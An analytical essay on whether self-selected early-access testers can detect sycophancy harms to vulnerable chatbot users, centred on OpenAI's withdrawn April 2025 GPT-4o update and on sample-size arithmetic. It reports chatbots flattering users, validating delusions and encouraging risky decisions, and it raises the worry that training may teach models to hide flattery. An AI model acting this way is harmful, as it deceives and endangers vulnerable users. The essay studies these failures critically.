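# Can self-selected early-access testers reveal harms that fall on vulnerable users?

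## What early-access testing is asked to show

Early-access testing lets a limited group of people use a product before its general release. Software companies have long run such "alpha" and "beta" tests, and AI chatbot companies now do the same with new models, the trained systems that write a chatbot's replies. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that the company withdrew the update within days. Its account of the failure, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), includes a plan to let interested users try some models before launch and give direct feedback.

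Early-access testers are an opt-in cohort, meaning they chose to take part, but the company wants to learn about its target population, which is everyone who will use the product after release. For many faults, such as a broken button, the difference between the two groups hardly matters because the product fails for everyone. Flattery is harder to test for, because the same reply can amuse one reader and do lasting damage to another, and the readers it damages may be few and may not be people who sign up for tests.

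### Who tries a model before release

Staff usually test a model first. At OpenAI, experienced model designers try out each candidate model in what the company calls "vibe checks", looking for problems that automated tests don't catch. The company picks these testers, who know in detail how the model should behave.

Red teams attack a model to find where its safeguards fail. The company chooses their members from its own staff and from outside. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes this work from expert probing, in which invited specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. One panel worked through biology scenarios it had devised and scored how much the model would help a novice. Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI offers them payment that does not depend on their findings. *Our first phase of embedded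 assessments* describes how the company began hosting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026. Some outsiders put themselves forward. Under OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, safety researchers could apply until January 2025 to examine upcoming models, though the programme looked for people who could build tests of dangerous capabilities.

Invited partners are another kind of early-access tester. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company previewed its GPT‑5.6 models in June 2026 with a small group of trusted partners and told the US government who they were. Constantin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026) reports that there were about 20 partners, all approved by the government. They used the models through a programming interface and a coding tool, and one aim was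 to learn whether the new safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Twenty organisations can probably show that, but they are poorly placed to experience the model as someone confiding in ChatGPT about a divorce would.

Users choose whether to join an opt-in cohort, within whatever limits the company sets on who sees the invitation. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to the old or the new version and compares the results. Nobody has to volunteer, so if the company draws from all its users, a troubled user is as likely to be included as an enthusiast. The weakness of A/B tests is in what the company measures. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and usage patterns, all of which record whether people liked the model.

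The staged rollout comes last. Staff give the new version to a growing share of users and watch for problems, and the company decides the order in which users receive it. By the later stages the participants are the company's ordinary customers, so any harm staff find has already happened to them.

### Sycophancy, vulnerability and exposure

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate a user when that is not warranted. Georgetown Law (2025) defines it more briefly as being "overly flattering or agreeable". In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five different ways of measuring it in the research literature and criticised researchers for not checking how people perceive it.

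In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked crowd workers to read a conversation between a chatbot and somebody else, then rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three dimensions: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Raters tended to trust a chatbot less if they found it more obsequious (the correlations were −0.26 and −0.34 in two samples) and more if they found it more excited (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no correlation with trust (−0.01 and 0.02). This is a problem for anyone who relies on testers' complaints, because uncritical agreement is presumably the dimension that does the most damage to a person with a false belief.

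A vulnerable user is someone more likely than most people to be harmed by a given behaviour, because of a lasting disposition or a present crisis. Vulnerability therefore depends on the behaviour in question. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) describes people whose circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm". It treats vulnerability as a spectrum with four drivers: health, life events, resilience and capability. It reports that 46% of UK adults had some characteristic of vulnerability in February 2020, though it adds that not all of them are vulnerable. That figure is far too broad for chatbots, because it counts characteristics such as low savings and poor numeracy, which matter for a loan but not obviously for flattery. The rise to 53% by October 2020 is more useful here, because it came from the pandemic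 changing people's circumstances and had little to do with their dispositions.

Psychiatry has for decades distinguished a person's vulnerability from the stress they face. In 1977 the psychologists Zubin and Spring proposed that schizophrenic episodes arise when stress meets an enduring vulnerability. According to the article *The Vulnerability-Stress-Model*, vulnerability is a trait and stress is a state, and the more vulnerable a person is, the less stress it takes to trigger an episode. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, apply the model to chatbots, treating long, emotionally charged exchanges as a new source of stress. They offer this as a framework for research and do not claim to have shown causation.

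The disposition and the crisis can occur separately. A woman who had a manic episode ten years ago, and now sleeps well and likes her job, has the disposition but is not in crisis. A man with no psychiatric history whose wife died last month is in crisis, though he may not have the disposition. A sign-up question about diagnoses would identify her but not him. If his wife instead died six weeks into the test, no sign-up question could reveal his crisis.

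Chat transcripts have the opposite problem, because they can miss vulnerability that users don't reveal. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. A transcript of the woman in the example asking Claude for a soup recipe would show no sign that she was vulnerable.

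Exposure is how often, how long and on what subjects a user meets the harmful behaviour. Hudon and Stip suggest measuring it by hours of use a day, conversations at night and emotional intensity. Subject may matter as much as hours. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, a broader category than sycophancy. They found such potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software development. Software made up roughly 40% of all use, and a cohort of programmers could test for weeks and see very few such conversations.

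Vulnerable users may also be more exposed. The article *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* considers it equally plausible that an existing psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which then worsens their condition. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions, found that users facing trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies. If this holds more widely, the people whom flattery harms most also receive the most of it, and an average over a whole cohort will hide the harm to them.

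### Behaviour, frequency and harm

A test might show that a model behaves in a certain way, how often it does so, or how much harm results and who is harmed. Each of these findings needs different evidence.

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot at four in the morning. He believes the departure times on his local bus timetable encode a message about the economy, and he is thinking of quitting his job on Monday to study the timetable full time. His sister has told him to go to bed. The chatbot replies that very few people could have seen the pattern, that families are often the last to understand an original mind, and that Monday sounds like the right day to quit.

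The exchange is fictional, but its tone is plausible. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages in the real chat logs it studied. Suppose a tester types the man's message as an experiment. She is rested, has a sense of humour, and finds the reply absurd. Her one-line report is good evidence of the behaviour, even though the reply was never going to hurt her. The man may be on the third sleepless night of a manic episode, and the same reply may lead him to resign.

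There is some evidence that bystanders can do what she did. Rehani and colleagues' crowd workers gave flattering chatbots an average sycophancy score of 4.09 out of 5, against 2.70 for chatbots that challenged the user; a second sample gave 3.94 and 2.92. But the researchers had told the chatbots to flatter or to challenge, so the difference was probably larger than it would be between successive versions of a product. The crowd workers were also given the conversation, whereas a tester has to think of the bus timetable herself. Some people do this unprompted. Noshin and colleagues quote one user who fed ChatGPT weak business ideas to see whether it would object, and describe another who posed as a different person. A tester who writes only as her cheerful self may not get the reply a vulnerable user would. Rehani and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and others (2025) in which training models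 to be warm made them more sycophantic, and more so when users expressed vulnerability.

One transcript proves that the reply can occur, and a hundred transcripts from people who were trying to provoke it prove little more. Estimating how often it occurs among ordinary users requires a sample of ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues could estimate from their week of Claude traffic that about 8 conversations in 10,000 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality.

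Harm is harder still to show because it mostly happens after the conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues distinguish potential distortion from actualised distortion, which they counted only where the transcript gave signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found actualised distortion of reality in 0.048% of conversations and regard that as probably a lower bound, because a person who comes to regret a decision may never tell the chatbot. Even a full record of the man's resignation would not show whether he would have resigned anyway. Finding out requires comparing people who got the same reply with similar people who got a different one, and both groups must include enough vulnerable users to answer the question for them.

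### Volunteers and weights

Volunteer bias is the error that arises when people who choose to take part differ from those who do not. Its direction can be hard to guess. Volunteers for a chatbot preview may be technically confident people with busy lives, but they may also include lonely heavy users who cannot wait for the next version. The problem also affects feedback buttons. In conversations that users had chosen to rate, Sharma and colleagues found an apparent rise in distorting potential between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not rule out a change in who gave ratings.

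The usual remedy is reweighting, which counts some participants more than others so that the sample matches the target population on measured traits. If people over 60 are 20% of users but 10% of the cohort, the analyst counts each of them double and everyone else a little less. Reweighting doesn't correct for traits that nobody measured, and it can't represent people in a manic episode if the cohort contains none. Statisticians use the term transportability for whether a result carries over from one population to another, and they have formal conditions for when it does.

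### Four questions for every case

The evidence on volunteers comes from medicine and opinion polling as well as from software and AI, and the same questions apply throughout.

1. Are the exposed people in the cohort? It needs members who are vulnerable to the behaviour and who also use the product for the subjects on which the behaviour appears.

2. Do they use the product there as they would outside? People who know that a company wants their feedback may keep the divorce to themselves. A fresh test account may also lack months of stored memory, which OpenAI found can worsen the effects of sycophancy in some cases.

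3. Is the harm measured, and for long enough? Ratings can point the wrong way: the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for distorting potential drew more thumbs-up than the average. Time matters too. Hudon and Stip relate a press report of a 26-year-old Canadian who developed delusions after months of intensive exchanges with ChatGPT, and a two-week trial would have ended long before.

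4. Does anyone act on what testers report? Before the April 2025 update, some of OpenAI's own expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway.

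## The April 2025 ChatGPT update and the plan for opt-in testing

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The company expected this one to be fairly subtle and did little to announce it.

### A reward for replies that users liked

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a set of prompts, several reward signals score each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals reflect whether a reply is correct or safe, and others reflect whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets.

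For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

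A made-up example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the ratings signal scores the frank reply at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. If the ratings signal has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are:

- frank reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*
- flattering reply: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

The frank reply scores higher as long as *w* is below one third. At *w* = 0.4, it scores 0.68 and the flattering reply scores 0.72, so training favours flattery even though the frank reply's lead on the main signal is unchanged. OpenAI did not give its real weights.

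### The tests before release

OpenAI's account leaves out much of how the company chose this version. The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on offline evaluations of intelligence and safety, in which staff score a model's replies to a fixed set of prompts. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

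OpenAI then A/B tested the remaining candidates on some of its users. A version known internally as HH clearly won. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI said that the users liked the model but did not mention daily returns, which had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team by that April.

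The last check was the "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which said that HH felt off. The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that Model Behavior set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test. The difference matters because vague unease about tone is much easier to overrule than a warning about a fault that the company had already told its models to avoid.

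OpenAI released HH because of positive signals from users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

### The wrong measure

The people in the A/B test had not volunteered for it, so volunteer bias is a poor explanation for what went wrong. The test group was small compared with ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, but it may well have included some people who were lonely or losing touch with reality. The company would have had no way of noticing them, because it looked at averages of how much users liked the model and how often they used it.

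Harm to a few people can even push an average like that up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of users are vulnerable. The other 99% open ChatGPT on half of all days whichever version they have. The vulnerable 1% go from half of all days to 90% of them, because the new version has convinced them that they are on the verge of a great discovery. The average change in daily use is then

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 percentage points.

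Staff would see a slightly more popular product. The whole of the improvement would come from the people it was harming.

Replacing these users with volunteers could have helped because volunteers can describe what they notice, including things nobody at OpenAI thought to measure. The switch would have changed nothing if OpenAI had kept recording the same things.

### Two days of complaints

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it on Friday. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was flattering them excessively and calling them geniuses. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, because this was the fastest way to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

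Some of the complaints were jokes. One user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more alarming examples. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth. Another reported that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT insisted the user was a messenger from God.

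These users were self-selected, since they chose to complain and were not sampled. Within two days they had found the behaviour that the offline evaluations and the A/B test had missed. This is good evidence that self-selected people can detect a behaviour, at least when it is this conspicuous, but weak evidence about harm. The person asking about soggy cereal was not going to open the cafe, and it is hard to tell from a screenshot whether the person hearing radio signals was ill or testing the model.

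The complaints also came from a very large pool of users. If one user in a million posts a complaint, 500 million users produce 500 complaints, but a cohort of 5,000 would almost certainly produce none. Volunteers would presumably be far more likely to complain, since the company has asked for their opinion. If one in a thousand did, the cohort would produce about five complaints. So a modest group of testers would probably have caught the problem with HH, provided they used it for ordinary conversation and somebody read what they wrote.

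Opt-in testers might well have missed the sycophancy in the version before HH, a late-March update known internally as GG. OpenAI went back to GG, which had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. But GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", which covers both GG and HH. Yet GG had been the default for about a month without drawing enough complaints for the company to withdraw it, perhaps because people notice a sudden change more easily than a steady level. Testers who compare a new model with the current one will tend to report it if the new one flatters more, but may say nothing if both flatter about equally.

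Meanwhile, people in crisis kept using ChatGPT, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as an echo chamber for some users throughout that spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. Reporters found these cases one at a time, so they don't show how common such crises were, or how many would have happened without ChatGPT. They do show that the danger continued after the public complaints ended in late April. The people most taken with ChatGPT didn't necessarily complain, and some had written to Altman in March that it understood them as no person ever had.

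### The "alpha" proposal

OpenAI's first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its proposed remedies included ways for "more users to test and give direct feedback before deployment". In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI turned this into a plan to add an opt-in "alpha" phase "in some cases", to hear from "users interested in giving us direct feedback" before launch.

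OpenAI did not specify which cases these would be, how many people would take part or how it would find them, and it did not mention vulnerable users. The phrase "direct feedback" suggests that the company wanted testers' opinions more than a record of what happened to them. OpenAI also promised, on the same list, to block a launch on the basis of qualitative signals even when A/B results look good. That promise may matter more, because without it an alpha tester's warning could be overridden, as Model Behavior's was.

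An invitation worded like this would attract people who enjoy trying new software and have opinions about it. Two posts on OpenAI's community forum give some idea of who they are. In *Early ChatGPT user using AI in real small businesses*, a volunteer asks to test new tools and describes users like themselves as "real-world testers" who work with the product daily and are "not just casual users". In the thread *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, someone asks how to get early access without being famous or a Fortune 500 company, and mentions using the models for work and open-source prototypes. Both offer professional experience as their qualification, although these are only two anecdotes from people keen enough to ask in public. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night because nobody else is awake would be unlikely to consider that a qualification, but OpenAI might learn more from those conversations.

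An alpha phase full of enthusiasts could, however, contain more people at risk than a random sample would. In late 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily, and they also analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, on average, the heaviest users fared worst both mentally and socially. That doesn't show that heavy use caused the bad outcomes. The number of testers at risk would depend on how many used the chatbot for company rather than for tasks such as spreadsheets.

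The same study grew out of an earlier release in which testers unintentionally showed real signs of attachment to the chatbot. In 2024 OpenAI gave outside red teamers, whose job was to attack the product, early access to advanced voice mode, which let ChatGPT speak in a humanlike voice. They thanked the chatbot more often than before, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The study later found that voice mode made no difference to users' wellbeing, so the testers' behaviour had revealed a genuine problem but not its cause. OpenAI also used the word "alpha" for the feature's first release to customers, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI to make GPT-4o Advanced Voice available* reported was a limited rollout to a select group of users.

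OpenAI appears never to have published an account of an opt-in phase for testing how a model behaves, and there is no public record of its size, recruitment or results. The company may have run one privately, and there are some public signs of alpha testing. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* reports that some users briefly saw an "alpha models" section in ChatGPT's menu. The models in it were agents, which carry out tasks with a web browser and other tools, and TestingCatalog expected them to appeal mainly to early adopters, researchers and power users.

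OpenAI has offered more recent tests of new features mostly to paying customers. Its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for September and October list trials of text messaging with an agent, automatic note-taking in meetings and suggested messages in a coding tool, none of which tested how a new model responds to people who confide in it. All three trials went to Pro subscribers, who pay up to $500 a month, and the note-taking trial also included business customers.

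### Measuring sycophancy in GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, and this time the company had a measure of sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, staff had the model reply to conversations representative of real use, scored each reply for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages that might elicit flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052, and the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers scored 0.040 (lower is better).

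OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, using a random sample of the replies that users received. Its prevalence fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users compared with the latest GPT-4o. These figures are preliminary, but they show that A/B testing, which OpenAI had used to approve HH in April, could detect sycophancy once the company measured it.

The figures also give rare evidence of how much a cohort's make-up could matter. Sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users, so a test with paying subscribers alone would have made the new model look somewhat better than it was for everyone else. That error is small enough for a company to accept. But a subscription is only one way in which users differ, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for people who were isolated, manic or bereaved. It also doesn't say how much sycophancy free and paid users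 met to begin with, so the percentages don't show which group still receives more of it.

A random sample of replies also gives more weight to heavy users, since someone who receives 200 replies a day contributes 200 times as many to the pool as someone who receives one. This helps measure how much flattery ChatGPT produces in total, but it doesn't show whether the remaining flattery is spread thinly over everyone or concentrated in a few very long conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that emotional dependency and distress are particularly hard to measure, partly because they appear to be rare.

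The commentary *GPT-5s are alive* raises a different worry. It grants that making the flattery less blatant was a large improvement, but argues that training against one bad behaviour may teach a model to hide it better. If so, opt-in testers would be among the first to lose their usefulness, because they can only report what they notice. Users remain divided about the flattery. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports complaints that it is as bad as ever, but says a reporter's five tests "told a different story".

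Volunteers might even have objected to the improvement. After OpenAI released GPT-5, some users said it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. A cohort with many such users would have given OpenAI plenty of direct feedback in favour of the more sycophantic model.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update, released on 3 October 2025, to how ChatGPT responds to users in distress. The update reduced replies that fell short of the desired behaviour in these conversations by 65–80%. Experts can recognise a dangerous reply without being the person it endangers, so testing with them doesn't require waiting for a vulnerable volunteer to come to harm. However, someone still has to supply realistic conversations for the experts to judge.

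### Who got early access in 2026

The early-access groups that OpenAI has disclosed since then look very different from the one it proposed. The company limited the GPT-5.6 preview of June 2026 to trusted partners at the request of the US government, which was concerned about cybersecurity. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), OpenAI did not name any of the partners. The preview lasted about two weeks, until the general release on 9 July.

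GPT-6 Astra came next, in September. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that only enterprise customers on OpenAI's cybersecurity platform could use it at first, which annoyed waiting subscribers.

Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in November early testers of Astra and its cheaper companion, Sol, complained of unproductive loops, tasks abandoned too early and summaries that were needlessly hard to understand. One tester spent days trying to improve a coding project and ended up with something that performed worse than before. Testers also praised Astra for spotting problems that other models had missed and for finding unconventional solutions.

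Feedback after the release was fairly similar to these complaints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most feedback was negative and that the model often failed to work out what its user wanted. Altman conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". Much of the feedback after release also came from people who chose to give it, so the agreement is between two self-selected groups. This is still some evidence that early testers can predict what other demanding users will dislike.

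None of the complaints Keverenge describes concerned flattery or emotional harm. But OpenAI presented Astra as a model for professional work, and people trying to finish a coding project have little reason to ask it whether to leave their husband. The lack of such complaints is therefore almost no evidence of how Astra would answer that question.

The testers may not even have had the final product. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days before launch, and that he believed some reviewers had missed them. Late changes are a particular problem for a fault like the one in HH, which seems to have arisen from a combination of changes that had each looked harmless. Volunteers testing an earlier build without the last of those changes could have used it for weeks and truthfully reported that it was fine.

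## How many vulnerable users a cohort would contain

Even a cohort that tests the finished product can only reveal harm to the kinds of people in it. The number of vulnerable users in the cohort depends on how common they are among all users and how willing they are to join.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some people belong to more than one of these groups, so the shares can't be added together. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applies these shares to 800 million weekly users, which gives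 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and used a detection system to flag conversations that matched. But a very good detector can still give a poor estimate of something this rare. If a detector caught everyone with psychosis or mania and wrongly flagged only one healthy person in 1,000, it would flag 7 people who are ill and about 10 who are not among 10,000 users. The estimate would be more than double the true figure. A stricter detector would flag fewer healthy people but miss some of the 7. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, and warns that its estimates may "change materially".

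The detector also can't find people who give no sign of their distress. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages and from 0.07% of users. If these users write about as much as everyone else, roughly six in seven of their messages show no such signs. The figures also describe a single week. Over a four-week test, the 0.15% could be the same people throughout, or a different set of people each week, for a total of 0.6%. The figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

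Sharma and colleagues report severe user vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations. This figure is somewhat newer than OpenAI's percentages and higher than any of them, but it is a share of conversations, not people, and is based on a different definition, so comparing them doesn't show whether the problem is growing.

### Crisis and disposition

Altman wrote in 2025 that there could be serious problems "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because people prone to delusional thinking are among those most vulnerable to constant validation. The reporters say 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to such thinking, citing studies they do not name. This is a rough estimate, but even its lower end is about 70 times OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania.

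Both figures could be right, because OpenAI counted people whose messages already suggest a crisis, while the professionals described a disposition that may never lead to one. The number of vulnerable testers therefore depends mostly on which group is counted. The table assumes that ChatGPT's users are about as likely as the general population to be prone to delusional thinking.

| Group | Share of users | Members in a representative cohort of 10,000 | Members if they join at a fifth of the usual rate |
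|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania this week | 0.07% | 7 | 1 or 2 |
| Heightened emotional attachment this week | 0.15% | 15 | 3 |
| Prone to delusional thinking, low estimate | 5% | 500 | about 100 |
| Prone to delusional thinking, high estimate | 15% | 1,500 | about 300 |

The "fifth" is only an illustration. People in poor health tend to volunteer less for research, but people who are very attached to ChatGPT may be more eager than average to try the next version. If they joined at twice the usual rate, the cohort would include 30 of them.

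A sign-up question about psychiatric history might not find many more vulnerable testers. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Before they fell ill, most of these patients could presumably have truthfully reported no history of psychosis.

### The rule of three

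Suppose that the cohort contains 3 people from the 0.15% group and that none of them comes to harm. If the true rate of harm in this group is *p*, the chance that all three escape it is (1 − *p*)³. This chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

So the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that harms up to 63% of such people. With 15 people the limit would be 18%, which is still too high to be reassuring. Counting each of the 3 volunteers five times, to make up for those who stayed away, would leave the limit at 63%, because the company would still have observed only 3 people.

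The same reasoning shows how large a cohort has to be. If each tester has a probability *p* of coming to harm, the chance of seeing no harm among *n* testers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, this has to be no more than 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. The number of people needed is therefore about 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If no cases appear among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For very small groups this approximation is too inaccurate (with 3 people it gives 100% instead of 63%), and the exact formula is needed.

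Suppose a new model harms 10% of the people in the 0.15% group and nobody else. The probability that a randomly chosen tester comes to harm is 0.0015 × 0.1 = 0.00015, so the company needs 3/0.00015 = 20,000 testers. A cohort of that size would contain about 30 members of the group, and the model would harm about 3 of them. If members join at a fifth of the usual rate, the company needs 100,000 volunteers. For the 0.07% group, the two cohort sizes are about 43,000 and 214,000.

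All that effort would give a good chance of one case occurring, and somebody would still have to notice it. One case would also be weak evidence that the chatbot was responsible, because some people become manic for other reasons. Comparing the new version with the old one would take far more people. If 5% of the vulnerable group came to harm with the old version and 10% with the new, a standard calculation shows that the comparison would need about 430 vulnerable people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding those 860 people in the 0.15% group would take about 575,000 representative testers.

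If harm is as common in the 5% to 15% group as in the smaller one, the same comparison would take only about 5,750 to 17,250 representative testers, which a large AI company could surely recruit. But if flattery harms only people who are already in crisis, the wider definition of vulnerability adds people who aren't at risk, and the company still needs 20,000 testers to have a good chance of seeing one case.

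The wider definition helps if flattery also does milder damage to people with the disposition, such as making a false belief slightly firmer. Researchers can measure such changes on a scale, so they can learn from every participant without waiting for a disaster.

### A trial with 981 people

OpenAI used scales of this kind in a study it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 2024. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial and a separate analysis of ordinary use. For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people through an online service and paid $100 to each of the 981 who completed it. Participants received a new ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

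The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of task:

- **Version:** text only, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice. Instructions to the model made the neutral voice "formal, composed, and efficient" and the engaging one "delightful, spirited, and captivating".
- **Task:** a personal topic each day, such as a treasured memory; a non-personal one, such as budgeting; or no set topic.

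Questionnaires scored loneliness from 1 to 4, socialising with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it from 1 to 5. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so those two scores can't show any change during the first few days.

After four weeks, participants were on average less lonely but also socialised less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Phang and colleagues reported that, among people who spent the same amount of time on ChatGPT, those assigned to a voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text. But a revised report of the same trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found no significant effect of any of the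 conditions.

The revised result seems safer to rely on. The time people spend on a chatbot may depend on which version they have, and the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. If an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking for longer, comparing people who spent equal time on the chatbot hides that harm.

Neither result is much evidence about vulnerable users, whom Phang and colleagues did not study directly. If the participants resembled ChatGPT's users, a group making up 0.15% of users would have supplied about 1.5 of the 981 participants. With about 109 people in each condition, most conditions would have had none. The 5% to 15% group would have supplied between 49 and 147 participants, or roughly 5 to 16 per condition. That is enough to reveal a very large effect, but only if the researchers had identified these participants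 and analysed them separately.

The 1,558 recruits who did not complete the study are a further concern because they may include people who became vulnerable during it. Participants did not count as having completed the study if they missed the daily survey for more than three days in a row, as someone whose wife died in the second week might well do.

### Heavy use and worse outcomes

The trial's clearest finding was that the heaviest users fared worst, but the researchers had not randomised how much people used ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues found this pattern regardless of condition. The association was modest. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between time spent on ChatGPT and change in socialising, so time spent accounts for less than 5% of the variation in that change.

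Heavy use might have led people to see less of their friends, or people who were already withdrawing might have turned to the chatbot. There is some support for the second explanation, since participants who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). But those participants also tended to socialise slightly more by the end (−0.069). This may be regression to the mean, because people who start a study in an unusually bad week will usually have a better one later, whatever they do in between.

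Longer use still predicted less socialising after the researchers adjusted for how much people socialised at the start, but that adjustment can't account for anything that happened during the study. A man who loses his job in the second week may stop going out and start talking to ChatGPT until two in the morning, and the data would look the same as if the chatbot had made him withdraw. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use the chatbot, which would be ethically awkward if they expected heavy use to harm participants.

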